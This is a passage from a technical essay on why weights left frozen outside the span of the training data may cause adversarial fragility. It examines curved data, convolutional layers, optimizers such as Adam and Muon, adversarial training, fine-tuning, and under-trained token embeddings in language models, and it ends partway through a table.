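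y₁x⁽¹⁾ + … + yₙx⁽ⁿ⁾,

subtracted from inputs with label +1 and added to those with label −1. It lies in the span of the data and depends only on the data. The result holds for any width and any start from which training succeeds.

A small example shows why a large margin doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose there are d training inputs, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to √d. Half the inputs have one label and half have the other. Each input x⁽ʲ⁾ has its own neuron, with output weight yⱼ. One solution sets wⱼ = 2x⁽ʲ⁾/d with a constant term of −1. Each neuron responds only near its own input, and every flip distance is at least √d/2, which is 14 for d = 784.

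Another solution sets wⱼ = x⁽ʲ⁾/d with no constant term. It gives the same outputs on the training set with smaller weights, so margin maximization favors it. But every input is exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. A perturbation that moves slightly towards every input of the opposite class switches on half of the neurons at once, and one of length 2.8 is enough to change an output from +1 to −1.

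Vardi and colleagues tested networks on random inputs with d coordinates, for d up to 1,000, including training sets much larger than the theorem covers. They increased the step size throughout training to push the loss below 10⁻³⁰. Nearly all the training examples ended up on or near the margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of every one of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

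*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends this work to clustered data, where the limiting network also classifies new inputs well. Haldar and colleagues based their theorem on that paper's proof, and their bound within the signal directions has the same form as the paper's result.

These results limit the objection. Longer training reduces the leftover weights' share, but it moves the network towards a solution that may be fragile for another reason. The two causes are also hard to distinguish by the size of the perturbation that flips the output. When there are about as many nearly orthogonal examples as coordinates, Vardi and colleagues' perturbation has a length of order 1, as does the flip distance due to the leftover weights when the output is 1.

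### Other explanations

Perturbations that stay on the data manifold need a separate explanation, because the frozen components have no effect there. Attacks within the data subspace also succeeded in Melamed and colleagues' experiments. Xiao and colleagues (2022), cited by Haldar and colleagues, used a generative model to learn the data manifold and construct attacks along it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe an early result by Gilmer and colleagues for data on concentric spheres in high dimensions, where adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. A sphere spans the whole space, so under the span argument no first-layer weights stay frozen.

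Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed the dimpled manifold model in 2021. As Haldar and colleagues summarize it, training first brings the decision boundary close to the data manifold and then bends it into shallow dimples around the differently labelled clusters. An input can then cross the boundary by moving a short way off the manifold. This model is compatible with weights left over from initialization. If the data lie exactly in a subspace, a boundary close alongside it needs a steep slope in the off-subspace directions. Only the frozen weight components can supply that slope, though training can enlarge or combine their effects through the later layers. If the data are curved or noisy, training can also create the slope itself.

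Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They measured its dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², where the λⱼ are the PCA variances. This ratio equals the number of variances if they are all equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero.

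For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the samples had a dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set of such high dimension comes close to every possible input, so a small change to any input can move it into the set. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but even the most robust network's set had a dimension of about 250.

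Fragility may cause the high measured dimension, rather than the reverse. The starting noise already has a dimension close to 3,072. If a network is fragile, moving the sample a short distance makes the network confident, so the sample keeps nearly all of the noise's variation. The sample has to move much further to make a robust network confident, and it loses more of that variation along the way.

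High-dimensional class regions aren't sufficient for fragility either. If a linear model has zero weight on an unused coordinate, its output doesn't depend on that coordinate, so each class region extends along it and moving an input along it never changes the label. Removing the frozen components from a network similarly enlarges the class regions in the off-subspace directions and makes the network more robust to moves along them.

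### Telling leftover sensitivity from learned sensitivity

Training for longer can't separate the two causes, because it also changes what the network has learned. For example, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) attribute the gain in robustness in useful low-variance directions to learning that had not yet finished. Shrinking the starting weights has the same problem. Three other tests would separate the causes better.

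The first test takes a trained fully connected network and replaces only the frozen components, the part of each first-layer weight vector outside the span of the training inputs, with a new random draw. The network's outputs on the training set stay exactly the same. If an off-manifold perturbation worked because of weights left over from initialization, it should now fail, and an equally short one should work in a different direction. If the network had learned the sensitivity, the original perturbation should still work.

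The second test attacks one network with perturbations made for another network trained on the same data from a different random initialization. The perturbations described by Vardi and colleagues and by Haldar and colleagues depend only on the data, so they should transfer. Perturbations that come from weights left over from initialization shouldn't, because two independent random directions in 752 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 0.04. Haldar and colleagues' simulated data would suit this test well, because an attack could be limited to either the cluster shifts or the directions that no cluster uses.

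Photographs usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the third test compares two training runs. They use the same examples in the same order, and their starting weights differ only along the low-variance directions. In linear regression, the fitted part is the same in both runs, so any remaining difference comes from the starting weights. In a nonlinear network the separation is only approximate, because different starting weights can also change which features the network learns. If perturbations found for one run also flip the other run's answers at about the same length, the sensitivity is mostly learned, and if they fail, it comes mostly from the starting weights.

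## Curved data, convolutions and other optimizers

The exact freezing result assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, that the first layer is fully connected and that training uses plain gradient descent. Most real training runs break at least one of these assumptions.

### Normal directions on curved data

The updates depend on the span of the whole dataset, so weights can train along a direction that is normal to the data at one point. On the earlier circle in 100 dimensions, the weights along 98 of the 99 normal directions stay at their initial values. The remaining normal direction is the radius, and the data determine how the network responds along it.

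In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output grows in proportion to the input's length, so on a circle of radius R the slope along the radius is exactly N(x)/R. Suppose the radius is 10, the typical input length for d = 100, and the output is 1. The slope along the radius is then 0.1, and moving the input along the radius can't flip the label until it reaches the centre, 10 units away. In the 98 frozen directions, the typical slope is about 0.7 if β = 0.1 and half the neurons are active, so a move of length 1.4 may be enough to flip the label.

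The random start can last much longer on a short arc than on the full circle, because a short arc is nearly flat. Suppose we fit f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b with the squared loss and η = 0.1. On the full unit circle, the influence of every starting value falls to 37% within about 20 steps. On an arc that extends 0.1 radians either side of (1, 0), x₁ is almost constant, so the data mainly determine w₁ + b. The influence of the starting value of w₁ − b takes about 9 million steps to fall to 37%. The slope of f along the radius at (1, 0) is w₁, so it keeps part of its random start through any ordinary training run. A ReLU neuron with a constant term may be active on only a short arc, so part of the random start can also persist inside a network trained on the full circle.

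*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) measured how the curvature of data affects a model's learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of how many parameters the data effectively determine. The data had five coordinates. When the fifth was always zero, the coefficient was 2.1 lower than for unrestricted data, close to the predicted 2.0. When the data lay on a paraboloid, a hyperboloid or a saddle, the coefficient was almost the same as for unrestricted data. Curved data can therefore determine weights that flat data leave free, but this experiment doesn't show how long gradient descent takes to learn them.

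### An open problem

Melamed and colleagues pose the general question as Open Problem 7.1. Suppose a network is trained on a sample from a distribution of labelled points on a manifold. Under what conditions on the manifold, the distribution and the network does a given point on the manifold have a small adversarial perturbation orthogonal to the tangent space at that point?

We can answer part of the question from the results so far. If M spans only part of the input space, as the circle does, every direction orthogonal to the span is normal to M at every point. The flat-data theorems only require the training inputs to lie in a subspace, so they apply here, with ℓ equal to the number of dimensions orthogonal to the span.

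The result is the opposite for data on a sphere centred on the origin. If the sphere spans the whole input space, its only normal direction at each point is along the radius. A ReLU network without bias terms can't change sign along the radius before reaching the centre, so no small normal perturbation flips the label. Harder cases include curves that span every dimension but have many normal directions at each point. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general answer.

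Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020) prove in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* that gradient descent can learn to classify curved data. They study two curves on a sphere, one for each class. If a deep ReLU network's initial error meets a technical condition, the network learns to label every point on both curves correctly with high probability. They verify the condition for one simple arrangement of curves. The required depth increases with the curvature, and the required width grows roughly as the 99th power of the depth.

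The guarantee covers only points on the curves. Buchanan and colleagues also bound the network's slope during training by a polynomial in its depth. This limits how short an adversarial perturbation can be, but doesn't show whether a short one exists.

### How the initial function persists

Their proof relies on the linear approximation that holds in lazy training. For the squared loss, this approximation also gives a formula for the trained output at any input, on or off the data:

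f_T(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

- f₀(x) is the output at x before training.
- X is the list of training inputs and y the list of targets, so y − f₀(X) lists the errors that training has to correct.
- K(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. To calculate it, take the derivative of the output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiply the two derivatives and add up the products.
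- K(X, X)⁻¹ allows for the fact that correcting one example also changes the outputs on the others.

The formula comes from the span argument, with each input replaced by the gradient of the output at that input. The total change in the weights is a weighted sum of these gradients, and the requirement that the model fit every example determines the coefficients.

For a linear model, K(x, x′) = x · x′. Moving x by z in P⊥ leaves K(x, X) unchanged, so the trained and initial outputs change by the same amount, w⊥(0) · z, where w⊥(0) is the frozen component of the weights.

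In the two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, K(x, x′) is x · x′ times the fraction of neurons active at both inputs. A short move in P⊥ leaves x · x′ unchanged and barely changes that fraction. Suppose the network is very wide, d = 784, ℓ = 752, and the only training input has length 28 and target 1. After a move of length 2, the correction learned in training is still 98% of its original size. But moving that far against the off-subspace gradient of f₀ lowers f₀ by about 1.4, so the trained output falls from 1 to about −0.4.

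Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent formula in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* and split it into two parts. The first is the function the network would learn if its initial output were zero. The second is the initial function minus the network's best reconstruction of it from its values at the training inputs. If the random initial functions average to zero, the expected squared error is the sum of the errors from the two parts, so a random start can only add error on average.

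More examples reduce this extra error on ordinary test inputs, but not along frozen directions. Zhang and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss is its two-class version), because its minimum lies at infinitely large weights.

### Starting with zero output

Starting with f₀ = 0 everywhere removes the extra error. Setting all the weights to zero would achieve this, but a multilayer network then couldn't train. Zhang and colleagues instead use antisymmetrical initialization (ASI), which makes two copies of a network with the same random weights and trains the combination

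(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′))/√2.

Antisymmetrical initialization (ASI) uses two copies of the network whose outputs cancel at the start. The copies then receive opposite gradients and move apart. An earlier "doubling trick" copies only the last hidden layer and gives the copies opposite output weights. Zhang and colleagues show that this trick doubles the last two layers' contribution to the tangent kernel K and removes the contribution of all earlier layers, whereas ASI leaves K unchanged.

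A network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained on 400 house prices, had a much smaller error on 106 other houses with ASI than without it. Its starting weights were five times the usual size, which makes the initial function matter more than it normally would. On MNIST, a network with four hidden layers trained with Adam and the cross-entropy loss also learned faster and generalized better with ASI. None of the experiments included adversarial attacks.

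In a linear model, ASI removes the off-subspace sensitivity completely, because the frozen components of the two copies are equal and always cancel. In a ReLU network, they cancel only while both copies of a neuron are active and have output weights of equal size. For example, take the pair

N(x) = σ(a₁x₁ + 0.5x₂) − σ(a₂x₁ + 0.5x₂),

with a₁ and a₂ both starting at 1 and a single training input (1, 0). If the target is 1, training gives a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0.5, and a small change in x₂ has no effect on the output. If the target is 3, a₂ falls to zero, the second neuron switches off and a₁ rises to 3. Lowering x₂ now changes the output at a rate of 0.5. ASI should therefore work best in lazy training, where few neurons switch.

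### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same filter to every patch of an image, so the gradient for the filter is a weighted sum of patches. The filter's component along a direction keeps its initial value only if that direction is orthogonal to every patch of every training image.

A 3 × 3 patch of a colour image has 27 coordinates. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain 45 million such patches, and any 27 linearly independent ones span the whole patch space. A direction would freeze only if the same weighted sum of the 27 values were zero in all 45 million. This is very unlikely for natural colour photographs, so the first layer should have no exactly frozen directions. Greyscale pictures stored as three identical colour channels are an exception, because their patches span at most 9 dimensions, which leaves at least 18 frozen.

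In a convolutional network, MNIST's 65 always-black pixels don't freeze any first-layer weights, because the same filter also passes over the strokes of the digits. But weights can still freeze in a later layer that has separate weights for each position. Suppose MNIST digits have a grey border three pixels wide, as in Haldar and colleagues' padding experiment. A 3 × 3 filter without further padding has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, and at 124 of them it covers only grey pixels. At any point in training, the filter's response is the same at all 124 positions on every training image.

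If the next layer is fully connected, each of its neurons has 124 weights per filter for these positions, and all 124 receive the same gradient. Training can change their average but not the differences between them, which leaves 123 frozen directions for each filter and each neuron in the next layer. An attacker who changes the border pixels makes the filter's responses there unequal, and the frozen differences then affect the output. Weights left over from initialization could therefore still explain Haldar and colleagues' result in convolutional networks, but only if those networks had separate weights for each position. A network that averages each filter's responses over the whole image has no such weights.

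Nobody appears to have measured how much of the later layers stays frozen in a trained convolutional network. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work, and Daniely's theorem covers only networks with random weights.

### Adam and sign descent

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. Sign descent is a simplified version that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

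This rescaling can move the weights out of the span. Suppose the gradient is (1, 2), a multiple of the only training input. Sign descent steps along (1, 1), which we can write as

(1, 1) = 0.6(1, 2) + 0.2(2, −1).

The second part is orthogonal to the input. If the input is (1, 2), the target is 5 and the weights start at zero, gradient descent with the squared loss converges to (1, 2). Sign descent with small steps ends near (1.67, 1.67), which has an off-subspace part of length 0.75. So with sign descent, starting at zero does not guarantee zero sensitivity off the subspace.

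*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for linear models with the squared loss. Let the rows of X be the training inputs and y the vector of their labels. If X sign(Xᵀy) is a multiple of y, then Adam and the similar methods AdaGrad and RMSProp, when initialized at zero, converge to a multiple of sign(Xᵀy).

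They use this result to construct a classification task on which adaptive methods fail. The first coordinate of each input is its label, +1 or −1, and the next two are always 1. Each input also has a few coordinates that are nonzero for that input alone. When most labels are positive, the adaptive methods give the first three coordinates the same weight τ > 0. A new input with label y then gets an output of τ(y + 2), so these methods classify every new input as positive. Gradient descent makes no errors on the same task.

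Adam still doesn't move weights on coordinates that are zero in every input, because their gradient is exactly zero. In a fully connected first layer trained on MNIST, these include the weights on pixels that are black in every image. But rotating the images as vectors in pixel space would mix the unused directions with the used ones, and Adam could then move the weights along the unused directions.

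The effect of weight decay also depends on how the optimizer applies it. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, the only gradient on an unused pixel's weight is λw, and Adam rescales it to a step of about η, almost regardless of λ. With η = 0.001, a starting weight of 0.036 nearly disappears within a few hundred steps. AdamW applies weight decay separately from this rescaling, so the weight shrinks by a fraction ηλ per step. With the same η and λ = 0.01, 68% of the starting weight remains after 39,100 steps.

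### Robustness under SGD and adaptive methods

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, analyse linear regression on signals split into frequencies, some of which are absent from the data. Gradient descent leaves the weights on the absent frequencies at their random starting values, whereas sign descent moves them.

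The simulation used three frequencies, one of which was absent from the signal. The best weights for the other two were 5 and 10, and the unused weight started at 0.02. Both methods fitted the data almost perfectly, but the worst-case loss under attack was 14.6% higher with sign descent, which implies the unused weight had grown to about 4.3 under that method. The full weight vector was only 7% longer, so the change matters much more for attacks confined to the unused frequency than for unrestricted ones.

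Ma and colleagues also trained neural networks, mostly convolutional, on seven image datasets. All three optimizers gave similar accuracy on unchanged test images. The table gives accuracy averaged over Gaussian noise and two types of adversarial attack.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.0% | 67.6% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
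| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | 69.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 67.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

Ma and colleagues added noise to one band of frequencies at a time to find out where the difference came from. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy about equally for all three optimizers. In higher bands, it did much more damage to the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp. These frequencies contribute little to ordinary accuracy. When they removed more than half of the frequency components from the training images, accuracy on the original test images barely fell.

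This pattern fits the idea that adaptive methods build up weights in directions the task doesn't need. But it isn't a measurement of frozen components, because high frequencies are weak in photographs but not absent, and Ma and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights.

### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that rescales whole weight matrices instead of individual weights. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that developers used it to train the language models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

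Each row of the first-layer gradient G belongs to one neuron and is a weighted sum of training inputs. The singular value decomposition writes G as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V span the rows of G and Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Each row of UVᵀ is still a weighted sum of the columns of V, so the update stays in the span of the inputs and doesn't change the frozen components. Momentum doesn't affect this, since it only adds up earlier gradients.

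For the gradient (1, 2), Muon's step is (1, 2)/√5, which has no component along (2, −1). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that when Muon starts from zero and trains on a single input with suitable step sizes, the weights for each output converge to a multiple of that input. Gradient descent reaches the same solution.

In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeatedly multiplying G on the left by expressions built from GGᵀ. This only mixes the rows of G, so the rows of the approximation also stay in the span. But rounding errors may leave the span, and the usual five rounds multiply very weak components by up to about 485, so frozen weights might drift in low-precision arithmetic. Many training setups use Muon only for hidden layers and train the first layer with Adam, whose updates can leave the span.

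Muon should have a larger effect on directions in which the data vary only slightly. Gradient descent changes the weights very slowly along these directions, but Muon strengthens weak directions. The influence of the starting weights should therefore fade sooner, and the network may also fit noise sooner. This difference may not last through long training. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) shows that practical versions of Muon can stay within a bounded distance of gradient descent's path.

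Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compare the robustness of networks trained with SGD, AdamW and Muon. They count an image as robust only if the network withstands all three types of attack on it. The best versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 were robust on 40.4% of images with SGD, 39.3% with Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. On the much larger ImageNet, the results were 20.2% with SGD, 16.2% with Muon and 2.5% with AdamW. These results don't test whether Muon preserves the frozen components, because all the networks were trained on adversarial examples, which changes those components under any optimizer.

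### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training input x with a perturbed copy x + δ, chosen to make the loss as large as possible. If δ has a component outside the data subspace, so does the gradient.

For a linear model, we can calculate the effect exactly. The worst perturbation of length ε is −εyw/‖w‖, which lowers the output times the label to

q = y(w · x) − ε‖w‖.

Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to w is −s(yx − εw/‖w‖), where s = 1/(1 + e^q). Since x has no part in P⊥, one step gives

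w⊥(t + 1) = (1 − ηεs̄/‖w‖) w⊥(t),

where s̄ is the average of s over the examples. With small enough steps, adversarial training therefore shrinks the frozen component without changing its direction, like weight decay of strength εs̄/‖w‖.

The table applies this to the earlier model with training inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), starting weights (0.1, 0.5) and η = 0.1. The adversarial perturbations have length 0.5.

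| Training | Steps | Unused weight | Flip distance in the unused coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 0.075 | 27 |
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 0.5 | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | 10,000 | 0.014 | about 800 |

The shrinkage slows once the model classifies the perturbed inputs confidently, because s̄ is then close to zero. In the earlier example of a linear model that learns a single input of length 28, with d = 784, ℓ = 752 and η = 0.01, adversarial training with ε = 2 removes only about 3% of the frozen component in 10,000 steps. The trained part of the weights quickly grows large enough for the model to classify the input confidently despite perturbations of that length, so further training does little to shrink the frozen component.

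With the squared loss, adversarial training keeps shrinking w⊥ even when the training error is zero. The worst-case loss is ½(|e| + ε‖w‖)², where e is the error on the unperturbed input, and gradient descent on it shrinks w⊥ like weight decay of strength at least ε². This agrees with Ma and colleagues' result that, among models that fit the data perfectly, the one with no weight on the unused frequencies is the most robust.

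In a ReLU network, the gradient for each neuron is a multiple of x + δ, so the otherwise frozen component of the neuron's weights can move only along the off-subspace parts of the perturbations used in training. If every attack used the same off-subspace direction, the weights along the other ℓ − 1 directions would stay frozen. Adversarial training therefore needs attacks in many directions to remove the sensitivity. Paiton and colleagues examined the decision boundary within subspaces of up to fifty directions and found that adversarial training moved it further from CIFAR-10 images and made it flatter. These subspaces may include directions along the data.

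Shrinking the frozen components doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy on flat data, but it may on curved data. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that adversarial examples with large normal components can distort the decision boundary. Its method accounts for how much of each perturbation lies along the data, and it improved accuracy on unchanged images without reducing robustness. One possible reason for the distortion is that a direction that is normal at one point can be tangent at another, as on the circle. Training the network to ignore that direction at the first point may then make it harder to tell the classes apart at the second.

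## Pretrained starting points and inputs never seen in training

The freezing proof holds for any starting weights, so their components outside the span of the training inputs stay fixed whether the weights are random or pretrained. Randomness only helps us calculate how large these components are and how they combine across neurons. In the earlier example with two weights, the second weight stays at 0.5 whether that value was drawn at random or learned in earlier training on data where the second coordinate mattered.

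A network that starts from pretrained weights keeps some of what it learned before, in the directions the new data don't use. But the later layers keep changing and may no longer match the part that stayed the same.

### Features and output layer that stop matching

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a new, usually smaller dataset. The network computes features from the input, and a new output layer, the head, turns them into an answer. Linear probing is an alternative that trains only the head, so it takes less compute.

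*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses a two-layer linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, where the matrix B computes k features and the vector v is the head. Under the squared loss, each fine-tuning input x changes B by a multiple of vxᵀ. If u is orthogonal to every fine-tuning input, its features Bu never change. The head does change, and it applies to every input, including u.

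Suppose the correct function is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), with target 2. Linear probing raises the head weight to 2, which gives the correct output for every input.

Fine-tuning from a head of zero changes both the head v and the first feature weight b₁. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at 1, by the same conservation law as in deep linear networks. Training stops when vb₁ = 2, at b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The second feature weight is still 1, so the fine-tuned model is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but its response to the second coordinate is 37.5% too small. The pretrained weight on that coordinate was right and did not change. The error arises because the head adapted to a larger b₁.

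Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts from random values or zero, then throughout fine-tuning the model has some error on inputs that vary in every direction. To predict correctly outside the span of the fine-tuning data, the head would have to come close to its ideal value, but it can't move that far without changing the features inside the span, which causes errors there. The theorem requires the fine-tuning data to leave more than k directions unused, and its bound weakens as the pretrained features get worse.

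The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head is then 2 when fine-tuning starts, so the error is already zero and no weights change. Weight decay helps against random components left over from initialization, but it would also shrink useful pretrained weights. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights avoids this, because its gradient is zero for any weight that hasn't moved.

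### Accuracy on shifted images

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six image datasets and ten sets of shifted test images. On DomainNet, for example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Head first, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training images, average of 6 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
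| Shifted, average of 10 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, shifted | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators closely followed the original collection procedure. The average gap comes mostly from DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet. On the other seven sets, linear probing led by only about one point on average.

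Fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images themselves, scoring 61.3% against 67.1%. The result reversed on Living-17, a set of animal pictures, when they used a network with worse pretrained features. Fine-tuning then scored 71% on shifted images and linear probing 66%.

A direct measurement of the features fits the theory less well than these results do. In the linear model, fine-tuning doesn't change the features of inputs orthogonal to the fine-tuning data. On Living-17, where the shifted images show other kinds of the same animals, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as predicted, but they moved 89% as far, so most of what fine-tuning changed affected both sets of images.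 Training the head first reduced both movements by a factor of 17 to 19.

### Later tests of fine-tuning

Newer experiments mostly confirm that fine-tuning can damage a strong pretrained model. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on ImageNet raised every tested network's accuracy on ordinary test images but substantially lowered it on shifted ones. Fine-tuning helped on the specialised WILDS datasets, where the pretrained CLIP model scored below 20%.

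*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found a similar dependence on the starting model. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones improved accuracy on DomainNet, where the pretrained model was already good, but not on iWildCam, where it was poor.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found the opposite of Kumar and colleagues' result on DomainNet. With a vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, linear probing had the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar image styles (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). The two studies used different pretrained networks and different combinations of styles. Weaker features for these styles could explain the reversal, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

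Li and colleagues also attacked the networks during fine-tuning, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1/255. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. They attribute the fall to fragile features that the network learns late in fine-tuning. The attacks could change an image in any direction, so the result doesn't show how much of the fragility came from directions outside the span of the fine-tuning images.

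For language models, *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that training the head first gave better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data, and changed the features less. The head's weights also grew much larger during probing, so a smaller change in the features could produce the same change in output.

*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text, as a starting point for robot control. Preparing the model with LoRA, which restricts each weight update to a few directions, worked better than full fine-tuning. This result supports preserving pretrained features, but neither study separated inputs inside the span of the fine-tuning data from inputs outside it.

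*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that pretrained features can deteriorate even when the inputs, here Gaussian, vary in every direction. The network starts with all but one of the features the task requires and has to learn the last one. In an experiment with 20 pretrained features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 examples, training the head first only delayed the damage. A head trained this way compensates for the missing feature, so it must change again once the network learns that feature, and the old features change with it.

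Two other methods preserved the old features much better. One trains the head much faster than the first layer, and the other penalizes the first layer's distance from its pretrained weights. Kumar and colleagues had found on Living-17 that training the head first worked better than either training the head faster or using explicit regularization. The best method may therefore depend on whether the pretrained network already has all the features the task needs.

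### Tokens as unused input coordinates

Natural photographs rarely leave a direction exactly unused, but text often does. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Mathematically, each token is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the first weight matrix selects one row, the token's input embedding.

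If a token never occurs in training, its coordinate is zero in every training input, like a pixel that is black in every MNIST image. The training data therefore contribute no gradient to its row of the embedding matrix, regardless of how many layers follow or whether the optimizer is gradient descent or Adam.

An unseen token resembles an adversarial perturbation in that the training data never determined the model's response to it. The resemblance is limited because replacing one token with another always moves the one-hot input the same distance, √2.

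Some tokens never appear in a model's training data because developers often build the vocabulary from different text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to a single document demonstrating very long Java variable names.

### How weight decay shrinks unseen embeddings

Weight decay multiplies an unseen token's embedding by 1 − ηλ at every step, as it does any other frozen component. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this on OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training data. They found 251 tokens with embeddings shorter than 10⁻⁶. None of these tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, and every token that did occur had an embedding with length between 0.11 and 0.60.

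The sample is less than 0.01% of the 5.13 trillion training tokens, so it can't show on its own that the model never saw these tokens. The row lengths are stronger evidence. The training schedule should shrink an unseen row of length 1 to between about 2 × 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻¹². Of the 251 rows, 250 had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹².

Random starting values would give this same narrow spread. OLMoE's embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, and the lengths of Gaussian vectors of that dimension typically deviate from their average by 1.6%. Among 250 such vectors, the shortest and longest should lie about 4% from the average, as they do here. Training seems only to have shrunk these rows.

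The embeddings of rare tokens receive gradients only occasionally, but weight decay shrinks them at every step. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay raised the loss on rare tokens but left it largely unchanged on frequent ones.

### Why shared embeddings don't freeze

A language model also has an output row for every token. To predict the next token, it multiplies each output row by a vector h computed from the preceding text, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. If a token has probability p and isn't the correct next token, the gradient for its output row is ph. Since p is never exactly zero in this formula, each step pushes the row away from h. With p = 0.01 and a learning rate η of 0.1, one step of gradient descent changes the row by −0.001h.

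Some models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, which is called tying. A tied row belongs to two layers, one with one-hot inputs and one with inputs h. An unseen token's one-hot vector is orthogonal to all the one-hot inputs from training, but gradients from the output layer still change its row.

Liu and colleagues searched 291 published model repositories for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embeddings are shorter than 10⁻⁶. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. In a sample of 979 of these tokens, 92% had output rows at least 0.3 times as long as the model's median output row. Most of these sampled tokens therefore had a substantial output embedding despite a near-zero input embedding, as expected from the gradients.

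Exempting the embeddings from weight decay, as in OLMo 2, can prevent near-zero rows in an untied model. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay applied only to weights in use, so the embeddings of unseen tokens stayed small but not close to zero.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo first exclude tokens that ordinary text can never produce. For untied models, they rank the rest by the length of the input embedding. For tied models, they rank tokens by how closely their embeddings line up with those of known unused tokens, because the softmax pushes all unseen tokens in a similar direction. They then test the most suspicious 2% with prompts that ask the model to repeat the token. They count a token as confirmed if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

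On OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the rankings closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the top 2% found 175 of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tied | Confirmed / tested |
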